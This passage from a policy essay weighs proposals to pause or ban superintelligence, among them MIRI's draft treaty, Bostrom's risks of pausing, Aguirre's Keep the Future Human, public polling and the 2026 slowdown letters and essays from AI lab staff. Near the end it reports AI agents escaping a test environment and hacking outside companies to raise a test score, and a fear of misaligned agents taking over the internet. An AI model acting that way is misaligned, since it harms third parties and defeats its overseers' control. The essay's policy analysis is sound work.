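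*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which shows what the prohibition demanded by the Statement on Superintelligence could look like. For legal purposes, the treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft limits the computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

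| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Disclosure of all code and data, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an older model, over 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones above the limit. A technical agency could allow exceptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology.

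Limits on computation would not work for long by themselves if algorithms kept improving about threefold a year. After five years, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need only about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which monitoring starts. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips could do that training in about three days. A single invention can also reduce the necessary computation suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

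The draft therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

### Inspectors, spies and air strikes

Under the draft treaty, any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of a smaller group could not easily train a prohibited model. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can spot them. Officials would look for smaller ones through sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, who could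 claim asylum in other member countries. Countries would have 120 days to bring all the covered chips together, though the search for the smallest groups is expected to take up to two years, according to an appendix.

Inspectors would then check that the chips were only running existing models or doing other permitted work. They could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the computations that the owners had declared. To enforce the research restrictions, officials could interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in sensitive organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers.

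The United States and China would form the council that governs the agreement, and other states might join it later. If the council demanded to see a suspicious site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council could order such an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages both countries to use.

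If a country broke the ban, the others would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined the agreement. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement might retaliate. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

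The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the ban once alignment researchers had years of proven success, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Development would then resume in a single project under global supervision. World leaders could also insist on solutions to other problems, such as mass unemployment. None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles. The council could end the ban only by changing the agreement by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely.

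### Why act early, and why for so long

Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, inspectors must control both what people train and how they use the system, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Waiting to act also gives companies time to spread more chips around the world and governments time to build secret data centres.

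Part of this warning may already have come true. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic in 2026, described earlier, suggest that this has changed. A treaty that let everyone keep using the latest models would now need strict rules against using them for AI research, and Scher and colleagues do not know how hard compliance would be to check.

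They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. But it might not be enough, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. They would therefore prepare for a halt lasting decades and let governments end it sooner if the problem turned out to be easier. This makes sense if governments can easily end a halt early, but the need for consensus would make that harder.

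Some AI companies hope to shorten the delay by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because weaker systems might not be able to solve the problem and stronger ones might be dangerous before they solved it. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have a real AGI to study. If he is right, a halt that begins before AGI exists would delay that progress. On Scher and colleagues' view, though, the short pause he proposes would come when the danger was greatest.

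### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if governments stop too early, people may see no benefit, lose patience and refuse to stop again when it matters. The draft explains why stopping too late could be disastrous, but not how governments would keep public support during a halt that lasted decades. Its best answer is to introduce the halt in stages. The first stage would include joint declarations, counting chips and research on verification, which would require little of the public.

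A pause might also move the work elsewhere, to less scrupulous companies, uncooperative states or secret programmes. The draft addresses this risk in detail, through export controls, inspections and the threat of force. These measures are much stronger against large data centres than against small groups. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could try to develop a completely different kind of AI, and that this would be hard to detect.

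If a pause exempted national security, AI work could shift to the armed forces. It would become more secret and more focused on weapons, and leaders could more easily use it to seize power. The draft has no such exemption, but it allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites. Some armies and intelligence agencies may want no inspections at all, and the draft leaves the details to later negotiations.

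Another danger is a sudden leap when the pause ends. If people kept improving chips and algorithms during a ban on training, the first developer to resume could use all those improvements at once, and society would have had no chance to adapt to AI systems of intermediate strength. The restrictions on research would directly address this danger, as long as they held. But chip factories would stay open under the draft. The council could limit their output but would not have to, so the stock of chips might grow considerably before the ban ended.

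Bostrom also worries that the powers needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track scientists. They reply that the current race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. They would limit abuse by keeping the new powers narrow, open to scrutiny and under the control of several countries. Their comparison is a good reason to choose a halt over the race, but a weaker reason to choose it over a short pause that needs much less surveillance.

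Finally, a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Each generation of healthy, middle-aged leaders might have its own reasons to put off the launch. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a single international authority would have no competitors. Scher and colleagues intend the ban to end, but the treaty's articles contain no mechanism that would make it end. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that the world pauses and never resumes between 1% and 10%, assuming AGI isn't very hard to build and civilisation lasts at least a few more decades.

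The table covers the remaining items on Bostrom's list.

| Possible harm | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Bad regulation adds paperwork but not safety | Partial: numerical limits are easier to check than vague standards |
| Nobody heeds the warnings, no disaster follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility | None |
| Talk of a pause convinces states that AI is worth racing for | Partial: leaders who understood the danger would see that everyone loses a race |
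| Members cheat, or accuse each other of cheating, and come into conflict | Inspections, and a duty to explain suspicious activity within five days |
| The economy shrinks and people become pessimistic | Partial: people keep today's AI, though industry and investors lose money |
| The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce | Partial: a halt limits new dangers from AI, but the draft offers nothing against the others |
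| Some campaigners turn to violence, and attitudes harden | None |
| AI companies unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside | None |

The gaps mostly concern the political campaign that comes before a treaty, and no treaty text could control that campaign. They matter more to someone deciding whether to join the campaign today than to a president deciding whether to sign the treaty.

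### A leader's pause, a national ban or a global one

Bostrom thinks the dangers of a pause depend heavily on who pauses. He would prefer the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause can hardly become permanent, although strong evidence of danger and some pressure from its government might persuade the company that catches up to stop as well.

A national moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control and a seizure of power by the government. He expects a ban designed by pragmatic officials to be easier to lift than one that followed a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow AGI once it met certain safety standards. This sounds better in theory, but he thinks precise standards would be hard to write.

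An international ban with effective inspections and no military exemption could avoid some of these problems, but it is also the kind of ban most likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. With weak inspections, development would continue only among cheats and states that refused to join. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

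Scher and colleagues reject these smaller pauses as too short. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That could be plenty of time for someone who expects a burst of safety progress just before launch, but almost useless for someone who thinks alignment will take decades.

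### What someone with a 5% estimate should want

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, because society takes strict precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. Their argument doesn't require readers to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster. But the size of a risk doesn't show how much a particular measure would reduce it, or what new risks the measure would create.

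Binder's model of humanity's chance of reaching safety, described earlier, helps separate these questions. The table assumes, as he does, that launch risk falls by 10% a year and that the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%. If the chance of the halt itself causing an existential catastrophe were higher than the figure in the last column, launching today would be the better choice.

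| Launch risk today | Chance of success if launched now | After five years | After the best delay | Highest acceptable risk from the halt itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 96.5% | 97.4% (16 years) | 2.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 96.7% (23 years) | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 95% (39 years) | 47% |
| 95% | 5% | 42% | 95% (46 years) | 95% |

If a halt carried no dangers of its own, even someone who estimates the risk from AI at 5% should want it to last 16 years. About a billion people would die of ordinary causes in that time. Someone who puts survival first would accept those deaths. In the equivalent case of Bostrom's basic model, someone who counted only people now alive would launch the AI immediately at a 5% risk.

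But the 16-year halt raises the chance of success by only 2.4 percentage points. If the halt had more than a 2.5% chance of leading to a civilisation-ending war or a permanent tyranny, launching now would be better. Someone with a 95% estimate could accept almost any such danger. The dangers on Bostrom's list are therefore a minor concern for Yudkowsky and Soares, but they could be reason enough to reject the halt for someone who shares their goal and is more optimistic about AI.

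Someone who wants only to prevent extinction need not count a permanent ban as a catastrophe, although humanity would remain exposed to other dangers. It might count as one for someone who cares about the value of the whole future, in which case a 1% chance of a permanent ban would use up two-fifths of the acceptable 2.5%.

For someone who puts the risk at 5%, a five-year pause also gives about three-fifths of the benefit of the 16-year halt, with less time for things to go wrong. The limited American-Chinese deal that Bostrom describes should therefore appeal more to this person than MIRI's treaty. If the risk is 95%, humanity would still be more likely to fail than to succeed after a five-year pause.

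These results depend on how fast safety research progresses. If it removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, someone with a 5% estimate should launch at once, while someone with a 95% estimate should wait more than two centuries. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are making very little progress, which is why they want smarter ones. If dangers from other sources carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the person with the 5% estimate should again launch at once.

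People who disagree about a halt today can still agree to prepare for one. MacAskill opposes an immediate pause, but in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he wrote that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future". Someone who estimates the risk at 5% has good reason to want that option too. Counting chips and learning how to inspect them would be much less burdensome than a halt, and later tests might show that the risk is much higher.

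## A good future without superintelligence, and the demand for public consent

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt so that somebody can eventually build superintelligence without killing everyone. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, doubts that anyone needs to build it. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025), he describes a world where people use powerful AI tools and keep making the important decisions themselves. His earlier essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, makes much the same case and ends by advising humanity not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever."

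### Why alignment would not be enough

Aguirre thinks even a superintelligence that reliably did what its makers intended would end human control, though many people who fear superintelligence would welcome such a system. A fully obedient system would carry out any harmful orders people gave it. If the system were benevolent enough to refuse them, nobody would really be in charge of it. If one country owned a perfectly obedient superintelligence, rival governments would see it as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it.

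Aguirre asks readers to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster than they do. With superintelligence the gap would be far wider, and he compares a person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern tries a chain of supervision like the one Barnett hopes for. It charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Each handover may seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only if its leaders happen to care about ferns.

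Comparing people and an AI to a fern and an executive leaves out the fact that engineers shape the AI's aims. Aguirre responds that engineers can train a system to talk as if it cared about people, but have no method that reliably makes it care.

Aguirre's goal also goes beyond survival. He expects that even if superintelligence gave everyone a long and comfortable life, people would live like spoiled children, with machines thinking, planning and deciding for them. Someone who strongly shares this concern could agree that a successful launch would bring everything Bostrom hopes for and still oppose it. Aguirre doesn't say how many years of life he would give up for self-government, so his case depends heavily on whether people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence.

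### Three abilities and two limits

Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks in the real world with little supervision, strong generality if it can handle many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the things it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous, GPT-4 is general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent, but none has the other two abilities. People have all three, so a machine with all three could replace them.

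His rules become stricter as the abilities accumulate. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three abilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, proof of controllability, an off-switch that nobody can remove |
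| Above either computing limit | Ban | Ban |

Only the last row is an outright ban. But Aguirre wants a guarantee to include an estimate of the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it, and nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a system with all three abilities. So his rules would also keep AGI off the market for now.

Aguirre's computing limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. The training limit was higher than the compute used in any training run up to March 2025, and is a thousand times higher than the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre's earlier essay gave example limits a hundred times lower for training and ten thousand times lower for speed, so he now allows considerably more room for powerful tools.

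A fixed training limit would soon allow more capable AI as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to train a system of a given capability keeps falling to about a third of the previous year's amount, a government would have to lower the limit to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after five years to hold AI at the same level. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits for this reason, or raise them if developers could prove that stronger systems were safe.

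He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems with all three abilities, so a victim would not need to prove that the company did anything wrong. Every company involved would be responsible, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases of negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or safe. American law already treats people who transport explosives similarly.

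Liability could start sooner than detailed regulation, since the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect. But liability is a poor defence against extinction, because no one would be left to enforce it. Aguirre relies on regulation and computing limits to prevent the largest disasters.

He would enforce the limits through controls built into the chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue, and officials could check its location by timing its response to a signal. One company makes the machines that print advanced chips, and another manufactures the vast majority of the chips, so governments would need to deal with only a few firms. The United States would begin by asking companies to stop training runs above the limit, and could withdraw the request if other countries refused to do the same. An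 international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would follow.

Aguirre wrote this when AI was still fairly bad at long-range planning. The systems that METR found speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026 probably come closer to having all three abilities. A government that adopted his rules now might have to withdraw models that people already use, which he warns is exceedingly difficult.

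### How much tools could deliver

In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that AI tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He would keep narrow systems with superhuman ability, general systems that answer questions but don't act on their own, and general systems with roughly human ability. Engineers could also connect several limited systems through messages that people can read.

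His evidence is suggestive at best. AlphaFold, a very useful scientific tool, needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary economic growth. One successful tool and one economist's opinion don't show that tools could cure ageing.

Aguirre sorts people's hopes for superintelligence into groups. He accepts that cures for disease, slower ageing and clean energy would be almost purely good. He thinks redesigned humans, molecular manufacturing and uploaded minds would bring large dangers as well as benefits. He sees the last group, superhuman advice and planning, as machines telling people what to do. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer with tools alone, and calls this "a real cost".

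Whether tools would provide almost everything depends on what people want. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, tools that made the average American ten times richer would deliver 90% of the benefit of infinite wealth, because extra consumption adds so little by then. The answer is very different for lifespan in Bostrom's 2026 paper, where tools that doubled the remaining life of people now alive from 40 years to 80 would deliver only 3% of the gain from launching a superintelligence that extended it to 1,400. So Aguirre may be roughly right about wealth, but he is badly wrong about lifespan if superintelligence could stop ageing and tools could not.

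Nobody knows how much sooner superintelligence would deliver benefits than good tools would. Aguirre points out that inventions often take far longer than expected to reach the people who need them. A superintelligence might design a treatment in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to test it on patients for years, unless people also handed over control of the trials and the factories. Superintelligence has less advantage over good tools when these later steps are slower.

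Tools could also weaken the case for haste without matching superintelligence. Suppose they halved the yearly death rate in Bostrom's basic model, while safety research kept reducing the launch risk by 10% a year. People who wanted only to live as long as possible would then wait until the risk fell to 10%, instead of 18.6%. From an initial risk of 20%, the best delay would grow from eight months to more than six and a half years.

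Keep the Future Human argues that if some benefit does need superintelligence, people can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". This is true if the wait is short. But about 8% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, and more than a third would die during a 40-year wait. For a long wait, the claim holds only if "everyone" includes people not yet born.

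### The Statement on Superintelligence

Aguirre does not rule out superintelligence forever. If people one day understand it well enough to build it safely, he wants "humanity as a whole", not a few companies or governments in a race, to decide whether to build it. His institute made that demand the centre of a campaign in October 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public must strongly support building it.

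Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusually mixed group of signatories. They include five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Other signatories include Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, the conservative commentator; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers included Bannon among the signatories partly to appeal to President Trump's supporters.

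More than 50,000 people had signed the Statement when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute lists 71,390 signatures on its page for the Statement, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatures show that opposition to a race crosses party lines, but they are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks because people choose whether to sign a petition.

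The organisers have not been entirely consistent about what they want to prohibit. The Statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin's announcement describes AI that outperforms all humans on most cognitive tasks, a level that a developer might reach much sooner. A law would have to choose one definition and find a way to test for it.

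The campaign has since widened to include trade unions, churches and campaign groups, which have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration repeats the two conditions. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that it contains 34 principles. Among other measures, its supporters want a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, which would rule out the legal rights Barnett hopes these systems will gain.

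### A condition instead of a date

Binder, Jones and Bostrom each decide what a good outcome is and then work out when to launch, or how long to run a risky AI, to make the outcome as good as possible. A demand for consent forbids a company or government to go ahead until the people who would bear the risk agree. They might agree next year, in a century or never, so the demand doesn't determine when to launch or how long to run the AI.

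Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara, from the first section, all found that launching today would serve their goals best. Someone who cares about consent would still object, because the three don't have permission to endanger eight billion others, whatever they calculate. If instead a well-informed public voted to launch at a 20% risk of extinction, the vote would satisfy the demand for consent, but Ben might still think the decision was terrible.

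The Statement demands both that superintelligence be safe and that the public consent to its development. Russell describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description covers the first demand but omits the second. If every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would remain.

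Even if both conditions were met, the Statement would not oblige anyone to build superintelligence. It also does not specify how broad the consensus must be, which public counts, or who decides when that public's support is strong. Support from a simple majority of the world's adults might be attainable one day, but if every country had to agree, a single government could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely.

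People can also value consent as a means. MacAskill includes public debate in viatopia because he expects it to lead to better futures. Someone who values consent for its own sake would demand it even if a wise dictator would make better choices.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute ran its own survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, just before it released the Statement (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). According to Hardin, 64% thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Robust regulation had 73% support, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development.

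The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", a figure he seems to have reached by subtracting the 5% from 100%. But a person can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence soon, under supervision. The 64% is much better evidence, although it comes from an organisation that campaigns for the policy. The question, as Hardin reports it, also covers only the first of the Statement's two conditions.

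A September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, asked about AI in general. It found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). (The two 64% figures come from different questions and match by chance.) About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

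People's reasons matter to anyone who hopes to win public support. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. About half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. A truck driver in Minnesota told the pollsters' reporters that his main worry was his own job. He might well oppose a perfectly safe superintelligence that left him without a wage, or accept a somewhat risky one that came with a generous pension.

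CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Respondents were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. These results are compatible with the institute's survey, because someone could want better medical AI at a measured pace and no superintelligence at all, which is roughly what Aguirre proposes.

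Other surveys found milder views. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) report describes mixed views among 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025, who saw both risks and benefits. Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement in March 2026, and a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. That answer doesn't show whether they objected to the pace, since people can be pleasantly surprised.

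The Associated Press poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. Bostrom's model would predict this, because young people have more years to lose and less reason to hurry. But young people are also looking for their first jobs, and the poll can't separate the two explanations.

All these pollsters questioned Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. The answers could guide a decision by the American government, but Americans cannot consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria, who would bear the same risk of extinction and may have more to gain from new medicines.

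### When the majority is wrong

Voters can misjudge a technology that few of them understand. According to the full report by the Future of Life Institute (2025), three in five Americans fall in a middle group for knowledge of AI. Most knew that AI can recommend films. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it can resist being shut down. Majorities nevertheless accepted the benefits as good reasons to build very advanced AI and the risks as good reasons not to.

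Ignorance of this kind may make the public too relaxed rather than too cautious, since some people have never heard that an AI can deceive its users. A defender of consent can add that a doctor has to inform a patient and then accept the answer, even if the patient chooses badly. But a majority that refuses superintelligence, unlike a patient who refuses an operation, also decides for the people who would have taken the risk.

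Many of those people are ill or old. Under Bostrom's basic model, someone with five years left would vote yes at a 30% risk, while someone with 60 years left would vote no. An ordinary ballot would give them equal weight, although the first person might not live to vote again. The Statement's scientific condition protects people if the public is willing to take too much risk, but it doesn't help the dying if the public is too cautious.

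One answer relies on the distinction Barnett's critic drew between causing a death and failing to prevent one. On this view, the dying have a strong claim to help but no right to risk other people's lives to get it. Aguirre would add that tools can help them in the meantime. A government that accepted this answer would owe the sick a large effort to turn those tools into treatments, since they would suffer most for everyone else's safety.

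The public might also agree to superintelligence for bad reasons. Aguirre expects companies to use even limited AI for personalised persuasion and manipulation. If AI companies used such systems to campaign for superintelligence, a majority in favour would mean much less than if voters had heard both sides from people with no commercial interest in the outcome.

### Asking eight billion people

No institution can ask everyone in the world for permission, and billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out. Aguirre calls for a global discussion that includes everyone, but in his detailed plan the agency sets the computing limits in talks with the governments that have signed the agreement. The countries that make advanced chips would negotiate first and encourage others to join later. This is better than leaving the choice to a few companies, but it falls far short of getting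 humanity's consent.

If the prohibition can end only when the public agrees, and the public has no procedure for agreeing, the prohibition is permanent. Bostrom worries about this kind of endless pause. Future generations cannot vote, although on an impersonal view they have the most to gain or lose.

Supporters can reply that developers want to change everybody's life, so developers should find a way to ask everybody. They can add that the public clearly hasn't been asked yet, even if no perfect procedure for asking exists. They could also accept less than a world referendum, such as votes in national parliaments followed by a treaty. Keep the Future Human suggests that AI could help, for example by collecting the views of millions of a city's residents and letting others ask about them in conversation. The same technology might one day let people in many countries deliberate together,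 provided they trusted whoever ran it.

Waiting for public consent also exposes people to risks they never agreed to, such as those from nuclear weapons. If superintelligence could remove such risks, requiring consent to build it but not to leave it unbuilt favours the status quo. People who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will accept that bias, but people who care only about results will not.

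### Whether the limits would hold

A prohibition on superintelligence protects nobody if somebody else breaks it. Dawn reports that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of slowing innovation and giving ground to China. Aguirre replies that China would lose control of a superintelligence just as America would, so the race between them will decide which country it overpowers first. That should persuade a government that agrees superintelligence can't be controlled, but a government that expects to keep its AI obedient will still want to build it first.

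The physical limits would weaken too. At 2025 prices, the 100,000 H100 chips needed to reach Aguirre's speed limit cost about $3 billion. He cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30% a year. After ten years at that rate, the cluster would cost less than $90 million, and many more companies and states could afford one. Developers might also combine enough permitted tools to produce something close to AGI. Aguirre admits this, though he thinks people could manage a collection of separate tools more easily than one giant system.

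He expects his plan to gain time and control but does not claim it would work forever. A government also has to agree to it first. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their support for pacing and coordination but insisted the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

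## The slowdown proposals of 2026 and the goals behind them

On 28 July 2026, two months before the debate reached the United Nations, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow AI development. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names.

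### A brake that nobody has to use

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a letter whose signatories believed that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wanted "the option to buy time", so that companies and governments could deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to buy that time.

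The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, and that they disagree among themselves. Because the letter does not call for a slowdown, it specifies no length, trigger or end for one. This helps explain why so many could sign, since someone who wants superintelligence within five years and someone who never wants it can both see the use of being able to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

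They asked a government for help because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both would do better if both held back.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. They had hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman, until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society enough time to "harden". Preparing society is a different goal from making the models themselves safe. Banks and hospitals might repair their software within months, but nobody knows how long alignment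 will take, so the two goals could call for very different delays.

### Amodei's extra year or two

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) asks for an actual slowdown. Amodei wants a "balanced rate" of progress that keeps AI safe, still delivers its benefits and takes account of geopolitics. He knows the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects that AI will be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

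Two developments had changed his mind about the pace of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

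Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. In his view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying them then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Bostrom's advice to pause late rests on similar reasoning. Amodei also mentions public consent, because more time would let society deliberate about how people use AI.

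He promises in his essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is hard to reconcile with taking an extra year or two, because he has put the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A two-year slowdown would use up that lead unless China slowed down too. China could slow down by agreement, the last of his three steps, or because it lacked the means to go faster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

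In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed what he called a speed limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted the 14-day version described earlier and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated each measure's effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the rapid phase. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research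 would continue. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that smaller-scale research will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The two claims may be compatible, since the next model can arrive weeks late while dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

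Even so, six weeks could make AI safer without changing any date. Anthropic transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, began moving over 100 more employees, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. For someone whose goal is survival, the delay is valuable because of this kind of work, and its value depends on whether the repairs address the most important dangers. Better security makes a model harder to steal but doesn't improve the model's own goals.

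Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. In his comparison to driving in fog, he now thinks Amodei would slow the car from 90 km/h to 85, instead of to the 50 he had assumed in September.

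### OpenAI's pauses

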